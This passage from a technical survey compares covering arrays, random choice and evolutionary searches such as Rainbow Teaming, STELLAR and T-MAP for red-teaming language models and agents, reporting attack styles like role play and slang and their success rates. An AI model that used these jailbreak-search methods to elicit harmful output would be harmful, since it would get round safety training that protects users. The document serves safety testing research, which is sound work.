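2. Subtract the average vector for similar prompts, which removes differences unrelated to the concepts.
3. Measure the angle θ between the two vectors, and calculate the interference as |cos θ| ÷ 2.
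4. Rank the combined questions by interference, without running them.

Interference is 0 when the vectors are at right angles and 0.25 when they are 60 degrees apart. The researchers then tested the ranking on combined questions whose steps the model could each answer separately. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, accuracy fell steadily as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions.

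They also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another language by comparing the vector for each fact in English with a set of directions that represent the other language. Ranking facts by this comparison beat the baseline in every language on the three models they tested, except for Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B.

These results suggest that errors concentrate in particular combinations, even when the model can handle the parts. But the threshold problem remains, because the model might barely be able to answer each part. In the language task, ranking within each language removes that language's main effect, but some facts may be hard to recall in every language except English, which would be a main effect of the fact.

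The errors studied do not include failures to refuse harmful requests, which may have a different cause. The method also requires access to the model's internals. A tester with that access could first check that interference predicts failures on the pairs already tested, then use the method to choose which triples to add to an array of strength 2.

### Separate effects, a few interactions or many

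The evidence that attributes have mostly separate effects is the two-by-two test of tools, the smaller Qwen3 models' tendency to give in, and the low share of identity pairs that Rahul and colleagues flagged. All three results come from direct tests for interactions, but averages can hide exceptions, and small interactions are hard to detect.

The case for widespread interactions relies more on indirect measures. Widespread interactions would produce hidden label changes and attacks that succeed on different requests, but thresholds and chance can too. Lu and colleagues provide stronger support because they predicted the difficult combinations in advance, but none of their tasks tested refusals.

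The evidence best fits mostly separate effects, with a few strong interactions that differ between models. For example, a tester who studied only the smaller Qwen3 models would not have predicted the crossovers in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. This favours testing every pair on each new model over relying on a list of dangerous combinations from an older one. Because most effects are separate, a failing row is not enough reason to suspect an interaction.

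The available tests cover an uneven selection of attributes:

| Attributes | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use and prompt structure | Failure to refuse | Little or no interaction on average |
| System prompt and manipulative style | Giving in to a wrong answer | 7 of 24 interactions significant |
| Disguise and number of examples | Attack success | Strong interaction on one older model |
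| Two identity labels | Ratings of a person | 3.0% of pairs flagged |
| Fact and language | Wrong answers | Errors partly predictable, interaction not isolated |

None of these matches any of the ten pairs of attributes in the chatbot's table. The closest evidence comes from Ford and colleagues, who estimated interactions between language and attack strategy, but only for English and Mexican Spanish. Their results don't show whether role play is unusually effective in Swahili, where both the model and the judge may behave differently. A tester who cares about that pair should measure it directly and have native Swahili speakers check the judge's verdicts.

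There is even less evidence about triples. The software studies could count three or more conditions because many of the bug reports described what triggered the fault. The language-model experiments in the table estimate interactions between two attributes at most, so they can't show how often a failure needs a third. The strongest argument for an array of strength 3 is therefore that it covers every triple without reducing the number of prompts per pair, as the earlier budget calculation showed.

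## What grids and covering arrays have found and missed in language models

The earliest covering arrays for language models turned up few failures. *Using Combinatorial Testing for Prompt Engineering of LLMs in Medicine* (Perko, Nica and Wotawa, 2024) reports that in the 2023 test of synonym swaps by Garn and colleagues, the models answered about as accurately as before the swaps. Average accuracy can stay the same even when a model gets some questions newly wrong and others newly right. The experiment mainly showed that a program could write, run and mark such tests without help.

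Perko and colleagues then tried the method on medical questions. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to diagnose one patient, a woman with fluid discharge and a firm, painless lump in the breast. They varied four attributes of the prompt: how the symptoms were introduced (4 values), the kind of diagnosis requested (6), whether age and gender were mentioned (2), and how long or detailed the answer should be (4). The full grid has 192 combinations, and their pairwise array has 24 rows, the fewest possible.

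They compared each answer with the three diagnoses given by a symptom checker that medical professionals maintain. Only one of the 24 prompts produced all three. The researchers take this as a sign of how much depends on the wording. Sorting their scores by the kind of diagnosis requested gives a simpler picture:

| Diagnosis requested | Matches out of 3, for each of four prompts |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
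| A probable diagnosis | 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| A differential diagnosis | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| An emergency diagnosis | 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| The three most likely | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| The ten most likely | 2, 2, 3, 2 |

This attribute alone accounts for about 60% of the variation in the scores. The best prompt asked for ten diagnoses, which gave the model more chances to match, and the scoring didn't penalise wrong guesses. With one patient and one answer per prompt, the experiment can't show whether the top-scoring combination is better than the others or scored highest by chance.

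### The order of answers in multiple-choice questions

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options change places. Four options have 24 possible orders. The researchers used a sequence covering array, which covers orders instead of combinations of values. Theirs has six rows:

ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA, DACB

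For any three options, the six rows contain all six possible orders. For A, B and C, for example, the rows give ABC, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA and ACB. No shorter list could do this, because each row contains only one of the six orders.

The researchers took 1,467 questions in eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. They asked each question in its original order and in the six new orders, and flagged it if any of the six new answers differed from the original, whether or not the original was correct.

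| Subject | Correct in original order | Changed in at least one new order | Changed in at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 88% | 21% | 10% |
| US foreign policy | 86% | 29% | 13% |
| Geography | 83% | 30% | 14% |
| Prehistory | 73% | 45% | 26% |
| Philosophy | 72% | 50% | 25% |
| Business ethics | 63% | 63% | 39% |
| Computer science | 54% | 79% | 51% |
| Algebra | 21% | 98% | 85% |

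The less accurate the model was in a subject, the more often it changed its answer. In algebra, it scored slightly below chance. A model that guesses at random will almost never give the same answer seven times, so the 98% is probably due more to the model's weak algebra than to the order of the options.

For four of the subjects, the researchers also ran all 24 orders. The six-row array flagged 78% as many questions as the full set in US foreign policy, 88% in computer science, 90% in business ethics and 100% in algebra. That is a good result for a quarter of the work, but the study doesn't compare the array with six orders chosen at random, which might have done about as well. If a question's answer changes in 6 of the 23 new orders, six of them chosen at random will include at least one that changes the answer 88% of the time.

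Some of the changes may also be random, since the model sometimes changed its answer even when the order stayed the same. If it strayed from its usual answer 5% of the time regardless of order, seven answers would disagree for 30% of questions, about as many as the array flagged in geography. Random changes at the same rate on every question can't be the whole explanation, because 24 answers would then disagree for 71% of questions, and the full set flagged only about 37% in US foreign policy. But random changes may be much more common on some questions than on others. Asking each question seven times in its original order would have shown how many of the changes had nothing to do with order.

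### ASTRAL's full grid

*ASTRAL*, by Ugarte and colleagues, is the published work most similar to the chatbot example. It uses a language model to write three prompts for each of 420 combinations of safety category, writing style and persuasion technique, 1,260 in total. The researchers ran the prompts in late 2024 on seven models from 2023 and 2024.

They first chose a judge by having eight models classify 353 safe and 353 unsafe answers, 20 times each. GPT-3.5 flagged 90% of the unsafe answers, GPT-4o 76% and GPT-4 74%. Llama Guard, a model built for this job, flagged only 36%. All four wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the safe answers. However, every answer came from GPT-3.5, so the ranking may not hold for answers from other models.

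The researchers drew a baseline of 1,260 prompts from BeaverTails, an existing dataset, with 90 from each category. On five of the seven models, at least two of *ASTRAL*'s three versions found more than twice as many failures as the baseline. On the other two models, the best version found 22% more (Llama 3) and 31% more (Vicuna).

This is good evidence that the generated prompts were more effective than the stored ones, but it doesn't show that the grid was the reason. The model that wrote the prompts also had examples of earlier successes, and one version could search recent news. Adding news search raised the number of failures on Llama 2 from 21 to 54 with the same grid. Measuring the grid's contribution would require running the same generator without telling it which style or technique to use.

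The researchers counted failures for each value separately. Role play was the most effective style on four or five of the seven models, depending on the version of *ASTRAL*, and technical terms were also effective. Neither style worked on the two Llama models, so the effect of a style depends on the model. No persuasion technique was clearly more effective than the others.

Counts for single values can't show whether role play is especially effective for financial crime or when combined with a false claim. *ASTRAL* mentions pairwise testing as an option for larger tables, but the experiment ran the full grid. Each pair of a category and a style therefore has 15 prompts, and each pair of a style and a persuasion technique has 42. This is the largest grid of safety prompts described here, but the published analysis doesn't use it to test for interactions.

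*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers the components of an agent instead of the attributes of a prompt. It reports scores for all 32 combinations of five optional components on 100 question-answering tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. The best combination had a single component and scored 0.28, while all five together scored 0.21. A statistical model with only a separate effect for each component described the 32 scores better than one that added every pairwise interaction, by a standard criterion that penalises extra coefficients. The lower score with all five therefore isn't clear evidence that the components interfere with each other, though small interactions would be hard to detect with only 32 scores.

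### The same grid on newer models

In January 2025, OpenAI gave the *ASTRAL* team access to its reasoning model o3-mini before its public release. In *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) ran 10,080 prompts on it. They reused the 1,260 prompts from each of the three earlier versions and added 6,300 new ones, 15 for every combination. GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and the researchers read every one it marked as unsafe or unknown. They confirmed 87 unsafe answers, or 0.9% of the prompts.

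But a filter stopped 4,491 of the prompts as policy violations, apparently before the model received them. Arrieta and colleagues counted these as safe, and acknowledge that they were therefore testing the whole system, not just the model. Without the blocked prompts, the failure rate is 87 out of 5,589, or 1.6%. The model's own rate may still differ, because the filter probably stopped the most blatant requests. The filter also caused masking on a large scale. The grid covers every combination, but the published totals don't show which ones reached the model.

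The check by hand also shows that when failures are rare, many of the answers a judge marks as unsafe can be false alarms. The researchers confirmed only 79 of the 122 answers that GPT-3.5 had marked as unsafe, or 65%. They didn't read the answers it had marked as safe, so the 87 failures are a minimum.

The most common category of failure was controversial topics and politics, with 33 of the 87. It accounted for 29 of the 55 failures among the new prompts, but only 4 of the 32 among the old ones. Arrieta and colleagues suggest that the news was responsible. The old prompts dated from November 2024, while many of the new ones mentioned the pardons that Donald Trump had just granted over the attack on the US Capitol. If this explanation is right, the failures depended on which event the prompt mentioned. The table has no attribute for that, so full coverage of the grid in November could not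 have found them. What counts as unsafe in this category is also debatable, and the researchers say that some of their decisions reflected Spanish attitudes, for example to gun ownership.

The team also compared o3-mini with a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) used the same 1,260 prompts for both and confirmed 15 unsafe answers from o3-mini and 151 from DeepSeek-R1. The filter stopped 565 of the prompts for o3-mini, while DeepSeek-R1 ran on the researchers' own server with no such filter. The tenfold difference is therefore between a system with a filter and one without.

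On DeepSeek-R1, technical terms and role play again led to the most failures, and the persuasion techniques again made little difference. Slang and uncommon dialects made up a third of the prompts but led to only 8% of the failures. Since the pattern recurs on a newer model, writing style probably has a real main effect. Its size is less certain because the generator wrote each prompt from scratch, so the slang prompts may have contained milder requests. Both models received the same prompts, so any such flaw would have affected both sets of results.

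### Failures that smaller test sets leave behind

A complete grid can also show what a smaller set of tests would have missed. Wan and Wang built one for questions about images. For each of 1,500 questions, they changed the image in 20 ways, such as blurring it, and the text in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors. Each set of 20 covers five kinds of change at four levels of severity. The original, the 40 single changes and all 400 combinations of an image change with a text change make 441 prompts per question. They ran these prompts on four open models, the newest of which is Qwen3-VL, from 2025.

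Qwen3-VL answered 658 of the questions correctly both in their original form and after each change applied alone. Of these, 170 (26%) failed under at least one combination of an image change and a text change. For the older Qwen2.5-VL, 155 of 540 such questions (29%) failed. But only about 0.5% of the answers to the combined changes were wrong, because most failing questions failed under only a few of the 400 combinations.

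The failures fell on the same questions more often than random errors would. About 22% of the Qwen2.5-VL questions failed under at least two combinations, whereas Wan and Wang calculated that 5% would if failures were scattered at random. When they reran the failures of both Qwen models, about 90% failed again. Most of these failures are therefore real, although some may come from two small disturbances that together cross a threshold rather than from an interaction.

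Testing only the most severe combinations still misses failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations of the highest levels, 11% for Qwen3-VL and 14% for Qwen2.5-VL failed elsewhere in the grid. In this experiment, the program generates new typing errors at each level instead of adding to those from the level below, so a milder version can spoil a word that the severe version leaves alone. Similarly, when a model words a persona or an attack style differently each time, the severe version doesn't necessarily include everything in the milder one.

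### Covering arrays against random choice and severity

Wan and Wang already had every answer, so they could try out different ways of choosing 25 tests per question on them. They treated the kind and severity of each change as four attributes and made 64 pairwise arrays, each covering the attributes in 25 rows. The table gives the share of failing questions that each method found. The method in the last column ranks combinations by how often they had caused failures in the other three models, on different images.

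| Model | Random | Pairwise array, average | Worst and best array | Most severe first | Ranked by other models' failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 44% to 60% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 55% | 47% to 64% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 41% to 61% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 47% to 67% | 68% | 80% |

On average, the arrays found 6 to 15 percentage points more of the failing questions than random choice did. The choice of array also mattered, and for BLIP-2 and Qwen2.5-VL the worst array did slightly worse than the average for random choice.

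The gap between the second and third columns may owe as much to severity as to coverage. Many mild text changes leave a short question unchanged, so the combination is just an image change that the model has already passed. For the arrays, the replay skipped such tests and replaced them with the most severe combinations that remained. Going by the published counts, this applies to nearly half of the 400 combinations, or roughly 11 of an array's 25 rows. An average array in the table was therefore partly chosen by severity, the method that outperformed the arrays. Random choice also skipped the duplicates, but it replaced them with other random tests.

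Starting with the most severe combinations beat the best array on every model. The chatbot's tester can't do this, because there is no way to rank a nurse against an engineer, or Swahili against Hindi, by severity. Ranking combinations by earlier failures is more promising. For the two Qwen models, it found about 80% of the failing questions with 25 tests and about 70% with ten.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models like Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Qwen3 models react to the same combination in opposite ways. Blur and typing errors probably make a task harder for any model, while an attack style works against whatever the model's developer trained it to refuse. It would still make sense to first run the rows that broke a chatbot's previous version, then the rest of the array. Collecting the other models' results for the ranking took between 327,000 and 420,000 test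 queries, so the ranking makes sense only for someone who already has those results.

### Four-way combinations against guided search

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, is the most direct test of covering arrays on safety prompts. It extended *ASTRAL*'s table to eight attributes, including politeness, slang and misspellings. It compared four ways of choosing combinations on six models, including GPT-5-Chat, with six two-hour runs of each. Three of the four were random choice, a combinatorial method called T-WISE that is based on four-way combinations, and *ASTRAL* with its original attributes.

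The fourth was their own search, which imitates evolution. It starts with 20 random combinations and has a judge score the answers from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). It then favours the combinations with the lowest scores, swaps values between them, changes a few values at random, and repeats the process with the new combinations.

On average, the search made the models fail 2.2 times as often as the best of the other methods did. GPT-5-Chat failed on 27% of its prompts, and the 2023 model Mistral 7B failed on 80%. The other three methods performed about equally well, and *ASTRAL* beat both random choice and T-WISE on only two of the six models. In two further experiments, on assistants that recommend places to drivers, the search caused failures about 2.5 times as often as random choice and T-WISE did.

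Sorokin and colleagues also grouped similar failures into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached. The four-way method and random choice never differed by more than two percentage points. On four of the six models in the safety experiment, both reached more clusters than the search (about 90% against 79% on DeepSeek-V2, for example). The search found many more failures, but they were more alike. On GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model to break, the search reached slightly more clusters than the others, 98% against 96%.

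Some of the extra failures may be the judge's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini both guided the search and later decided which answers had failed. It scored 0.79 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, so a search for low scores will also collect prompts whose answers the judge tends to score too low. Random choice and covering arrays don't have this bias because they don't use the scores.

The team has since repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), with more than a million tests in 18 configurations. All the guided methods found substantially more failures than random and combinatorial selection in nearly every configuration. A version of the search that rewards variety found fewer failures than the plain version but more types of failure.

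### Do covering arrays find more failures per prompt?

On average, a covering array without constraints should find as many failures as the same number of random prompts, whatever causes the failures. Suppose the chatbot's tester takes the 80-row array and numbers the personas at random, then does the same for the values of the other attributes. Each row is then equally likely to be any of the 9,600 combinations, just like a random prompt, so the expected number of failures in the 80 rows is the same as in 80 random prompts.

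The array helps by spreading the tests evenly. Suppose one pair of a risk category and an attack style always fails and nothing else does. The array contains exactly one failing row. A set of 80 random prompts also contains one failure on average, but some sets contain several, and the earlier comparison implies that 37% miss the pair.

So the similar failure rates of random choice and T-WISE in *STELLAR* are unsurprising and aren't evidence against covering arrays. The number of clusters is a fairer measure, but each run had about 1,000 tests, which is too many for an array to improve much on random choice. In the chatbot example, 1,000 random prompts would almost certainly include any given pair of risk category and attack style, and would have an 88% chance of including any given triple of risk category, attack style and persona.

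Wan and Wang used the right measure, the share of failing questions found, and a suitably small budget, but their result is hard to interpret because severe combinations filled the gaps. Chandrasekaran and colleagues and Perko and colleagues didn't compare their arrays with random choice. So none of these studies shows that a covering array finds more failures in a language model than the same number of random prompts from the same grid. For now, the case for covering arrays rests on arithmetic and on evidence from conventional software that better coverage finds more faults.

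The missing experiment would require no new prompts, because the *ASTRAL* runs already include three prompts for every combination in the grid, on several models. Anyone with the verdicts could replay thousands of 84-row pairwise arrays and as many random sets of 84 combinations, and count how often each method missed a pair that fails consistently.

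## How Rainbow Teaming's archive relates to a covering array

The guided search in *STELLAR* found many more failures than covering arrays did, but on most models its failures were more alike. Rainbow Teaming is a search method designed to avoid this similarity. It sorts prompts by risk category and attack style into a grid called an archive, and keeps the most harmful prompt found for each cell. The cells are the same pairs of values that a strength-2 covering array must contain for those two attributes. The methods differ in how they test each pair and how they treat every other attribute.

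### MAP-Elites

Rainbow Teaming adapts MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Most search algorithms look for a single best solution, while MAP-Elites looks for the best solution of each kind, such as the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. The user chooses a score, here speed, and the attributes that define the cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

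1. Generate some random designs, measure the attributes and score of each, and put each one in the matching cell. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its design.
3. Measure the copy's attributes and score.
4. Put the copy in the cell that matches its attributes if that cell is empty or holds a worse design.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

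A copy may land in a different cell from its parent. This helps the search, because a good design for one cell may be only a few changes away from a good design for another.

The algorithm has to measure each copy because nobody can tell in advance which change to a blueprint will produce a robot of a given weight. Mouret and Clune note that if a designer could move directly from cell to cell, trying every cell would be enough and MAP-Elites would be unnecessary. Prompts almost allow this, because a tester who wants a Swahili prompt can ask a writer for one, and a covering array depends on such requests being possible. But each cell contains countless possible prompts, and finding the most harmful one still takes a search.

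### How Rainbow Teaming fills its archive

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play and slang. This gives an archive of 100 cells. One language model, Llama 2 70B, both wrote the prompts and judged the responses. After generating a first set of prompts, the program repeats these steps:

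1. Pick a parent prompt at random from the archive.
2. Choose a different cell as the target, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
3. Have the writing model change the parent twice, first to fit the target's risk category and then its attack style.
4. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send the new prompt to the model under test.
6. Have the judge compare the response with the one from the prompt already in the target cell. The judge does this several times with the order swapped, and the majority decides which response is more harmful.
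7. If the new prompt wins, store it in the cell in place of the old one.

For example, the program might turn a role-play prompt about planning a crime into a misspelled prompt about fraud.

The judge compares responses instead of scoring them, partly because a search can exploit a scorer's mistakes. When scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, were used instead, Llama Guard rated the resulting prompts as more successful, but GPT-4 rated them as less successful.

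After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the archived prompts successful against both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These models, from 2023 and 2024, are now outdated. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that Rainbow Teaming also helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3.

Rainbow Teaming tested whether reusing prompts across cells helps by comparing the full method with two baselines. One baseline wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cells. The full method beat both on Llama 2 7B. A separate experiment used an archive with three attributes to search for trivia questions that a model would get wrong. The full method filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for the baseline that wrote every question from scratch.

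### What a filled archive covers

A filled archive with K attributes has a prompt for every combination of their values. If every prompt fits its cell, the archive is a covering array of strength K for those attributes, but it does not guarantee coverage of any other attribute.

For the chatbot, an archive over risk category and attack style would have 80 cells. Suppose the writing model fills them with English prompts that have no persona and ask for plain prose, because nobody told it to do anything else. The archive then covers:

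- all 80 pairs of a risk category and an attack style
- 54 pairs that combine one of the 18 risk categories and attack styles with English, no persona or plain prose
- 3 pairs among English, no persona and plain prose

That is 137 of the 424 pairs, or 32%. The 80-row array covers all 424 with the same number of prompts, because every row also specifies a persona, a language and a format.

Adding those three attributes to the archive would increase it from 80 cells to 9,600. Filling it would take a great deal of computation, because the search makes many attempts per cell. Samvelyan and colleagues processed prompts in batches of at least 16, so 2,000 iterations produced at least 32,000 candidates. The similarity filter removed about 24% of them, which leaves an average of at least 240 tests per cell. At that rate, 9,600 cells would take 2.3 million tests, while an 80-row covering array would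 take 19,200.

### The worst prompt and the average prompt

An archive and an array measure different things even when they cover the same pairs. Let f(x) be the probability that prompt x gets a harmful answer. For any one cell:

- **an archive looks for the largest f(x) among the prompts that fit the cell**
- **an array estimates the average f(x) over the prompts a tester writes for the cell**

The largest value matters for a determined attacker, who can keep trying until something works, while the average indicates how often prompts of that kind fail. An archive's success rate is therefore different from the failure rate of individual prompts. If every prompt had an independent 1% chance of a successful attack, 240 attempts would break a cell 91% of the time, since 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰ = 0.91. Testing the same model would then give a failure rate of about 1% with the array and a success rate of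 about 91% with the archive.

An experiment on AI agents shows how large this difference can be in practice. *T-MAP* (2026) uses an archive of eight risk categories by eight attack styles, and counts a cell as broken only if the agent carries out the harmful goal with its tools. The main experiments tested GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, with five sets of tools. The table compares several ways of filling the 64 cells:

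| Method | Prompts | Cells broken, average of five tool sets | Cells broken, file-system tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new prompt per cell | 64 | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| New prompts, keeping the best in each cell | 300 | 10.0% | 31.2% |
| Improving each cell's own prompt | 300 | 15.6% | 40.6% |
| Rewriting prompts from other cells, as in Rainbow Teaming | 300 | 32.5% | 71.9% |
| T-MAP | 300 | 57.8% | 84.4% |

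The first method amounts to a covering array with one prompt per row, because a strength-2 array for two attributes is the full grid. With the file-system tools, it succeeded in 5 of the 64 cells. The second method, which wrote 300 unrelated prompts and kept the best in each cell, succeeded in 20. Repetition alone would produce about the same result. If every prompt had a 7.8% chance of success, 4.7 prompts per cell would succeed in 32% of the cells. The number of successful cells quadrupled even though the agent was no less safe and the second method learned nothing from earlier attempts.

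The next two rows support reusing prompts across cells, which on average broke twice as many cells as improving each cell's own prompt. T-MAP also has a model analyse why the parent prompt worked and why the target cell's prompt failed, and it records which sequences of tool calls have succeeded so far.

#### Drifting to easier requests

An archive cell fixes the risk category but not the request, so the search can drift towards requests that the model is more likely to answer. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran their method on 100 specific harmful requests, with the same ten attack styles. Llama Guard classified only 66 of the 1,000 prompts as successful, even with four tries each, and another classifier counted only 8. That was more than a rival method achieved, but far below 92%. The chatbot's array avoids this drift because the tester fixes the base requests in advance.

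A search can also collect prompts that the judge misclassified, as may have happened in *STELLAR*. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that elicit help with cyberattacks, their automated judges marked every prompt in the archives as successful. Human experts put the success rate at 80% to 94%, depending on the model.

#### Comparing two models

An archive built against one model is a poor way to compare it with another, because the search has selected prompts that work on the first model. Samvelyan and colleagues ran each model's archive on the others, and counted a prompt as successful if Llama Guard flagged any of four responses:

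| Archive built against | Success on Llama 2 7B | Success on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 96% |

Llama 2 looks less safe than Mistral with the first archive and far safer with the second. Running a separate search on each model is fairer, but it gave attack success rates of 92% for Llama 2 and 98% for Mistral, which are too close to the maximum to show much difference. A covering array doesn't have this bias, as long as the tester writes the prompts without trying them on either model first.

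### When a cell stays unbroken

Mouret and Clune note that MAP-Elites can leave a cell empty either because no solution of that kind exists or because the search failed to find one. Likewise, when Rainbow Teaming finds no successful prompt for a cell, the model may be robust to that combination of attributes, or the search may have been too weak.

Results from a later method suggest that weak search is often the reason. *RainbowPlus*, by Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold instead of one prompt per cell. It writes 20 candidates in each iteration and scores them independently, which avoids comparing each one with everything already in the cell. The researchers also tested a version that keeps only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, to allow a fairer comparison with Rainbow Teaming. These are the success rates in two of their experiments, on models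 from 2024:

| Model tested | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, best prompt per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 89% |
| Ministral 8B | 54% | 96% |

A tester who had run only Rainbow Teaming on Gemma would have concluded that the model was safe in nearly every cell. Part of the gain may come from writing 20 candidates per iteration, and part from the judge, since the classifier that guided the search was a smaller relative of the one that measured success. Even so, the gap of 86 percentage points is too large for a tester to assume that Gemma's unbroken cells are safe.

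The full version of RainbowPlus stored about 10,400 prompts for Ministral, compared with Rainbow Teaming's 100. A developer can use the extra prompts to see many ways of breaking the model within the same cell, but can't calculate a failure rate from them because the program discards the prompts that score badly.

A row of a covering array that passes every test doesn't rule out a successful attack either. But if its prompts are independent, enough passes rule out a given failure rate, as calculated earlier. That calculation doesn't work for an unbroken cell in an archive, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones.

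Fixed prompts become much less informative once a developer has trained on similar ones. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 prompts from their archives, and the attack success rate on 300 held-out archive prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the trained model still reached a success rate of 39%. A developer who reruns a covering array after such training should therefore write new prompts for its rows, and preferably run a search as well.

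### Assigning prompts to cells by instruction

MAP-Elites measures each new design before placing it, but Rainbow Teaming puts a prompt in the cell it was written for without checking that it fits. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for this:

- A classifier that assigned prompts to cells could make mistakes.
- A writing model left to choose for itself might neglect whole categories.
- Choosing the cell first lets the program concentrate on cells where it has no effective prompt yet.

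Image generation provides good evidence for the second reason. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) generated 40,000 images with a prompt that asked only for a car, and sorted them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car. At least one combination made up less than 0.01% of the images. When the prompts named each combination equally often, every combination made up at least 0.5% of the images, compared with the 1% that an even spread would give.

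When a model is instructed to produce certain attributes, its output may not have them. In the car experiment, the classifier that sorted the images agreed with the requested combination about 89% of the time. Rainbow Teaming has an additional problem because it creates each new prompt by rewriting an old one. If the writing model adds misspellings to a role-play prompt, the role play may remain. The result in the misspellings cell then makes the target model appear vulnerable to misspellings, even if the attack worked only because of the role play.

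One effective prompt could fill many cells this way. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and they added the similarity filter to keep near-copies out. Removing the filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the similarity between prompts from 0.42 to 0.79, on a measure with a maximum of 1. The filter compares a prompt only with its parent, so it can't remove every near-copy.

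A hundred broken cells may reflect fewer than a hundred different weaknesses. In *T-MAP*, the search broke an average of 37 of the 64 cells but found only about 22 distinct sequences of tool calls that achieved a harmful goal.

Rainbow Teaming's evaluation includes a partial check on the risk category. Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the response violated the category of the prompt's own cell, and the success rate against Llama 2 7B was still 95%. The evaluation had no such check on the attack style, but a tester can add one with the same blind labelling used for the rows of a covering array.

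### Covering arrays against evolution on image classifiers

Apart from *STELLAR*, the closest comparison of a covering array with a guided search is by Metzen and colleagues, who studied which kinds of minivan an image classifier mistakes for other vehicles. They described each image by five attributes: viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. The full grid has 18,720 combinations, and their array of strength 3 has 1,230 rows, just above the lower limit of 15 × 13 × 6 = 1,170. An image generator made 16 pictures for each row.

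They also ran an evolutionary search for the combination most often mistaken for a pickup truck. With the same number of combinations tested, it found one that was mistaken for a pickup slightly more often than any found by arrays of strength 3, 4 or 5. But it did less well at finding other mistakes, such as confusing minivans with police vans or snowplows, so each type of mistake would need its own search. A single array did reasonably well on all of them, because the classifier gives every image a score for every type of vehicle.

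The search had a much smaller advantage in the image study than in *STELLAR*. This may be partly because the image study recorded the worst combination found so far, while *STELLAR* counted every failure. Once a search finds a weak spot, it can keep producing similar failures without finding a worse one.

The result is relevant to chatbots because testers often care about more than one kind of failure. They can check the same set of responses for harmful advice, invented facts and needless refusals, whereas a search guided by harmfulness would mostly collect harmful answers. However, an image classifier is very different from a chatbot, and this search only chose combinations of values, while Rainbow Teaming also tries to improve the wording of each prompt.

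The image study also found a failure that depended on several attributes together. One classifier labelled 300 of 1,000 pictures of a small orange minivan, seen from behind in a snowy forest, as snowplows. Adding only one of these attributes to a neutral picture did not mislead it. The researchers' analysis suggests that it takes at least three attributes to explain most of the variation in snowplow errors, so pairs alone would not be enough for this classifier.

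### Combining the two methods

A tester could use a covering array to decide which combinations to test and an archive search to look for the worst prompt in each. A narrow literature search found no work that combines covering arrays with MAP-Elites, but it could have missed work that uses other terms. The two designs below are therefore untested proposals.

#### Array rows as cells

The chatbot's 80-row array contains every pair of a risk category and an attack style exactly once, so its rows can serve as the cells of an 80-cell archive. Each cell then also specifies a persona, a language and a format. The program picks a parent prompt from any row, rewrites it to fit a target row, and keeps whichever prompt gets the more harmful response. If the prompts fit their rows, the finished archive covers all 424 pairs instead of perhaps 137, without any extra cells.

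The tester can still estimate failure rates by keeping the results of the first prompts separate from those of the search. With a budget of 2,400, estimating the rates from five new prompts per row would use 400. The other 2,000 would allow 25 search attempts per row, starting from those first prompts. This is far fewer than the 240 or more in Rainbow Teaming, so the search would probably leave more cells unbroken.

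This design would require five rewrites for every new prompt instead of two, because Rainbow Teaming rewrites a prompt once for each attribute. The extra rewrites would create more chances for one attribute to spoil another. Each risk-style pair would also have only one persona, language and format. If a model fails on fraud with role play only in Swahili, and the row for that pair specifies Hindi, the search can't find the failure by changing the wording.

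#### One archive per pair of attributes

The alternative is to build ten small archives, one for each pair of attributes, with 424 cells in total. Each cell fixes two values, and the search varies the other three. In the cell for fraud and role play, for example, Swahili could turn out to be the language that works best.

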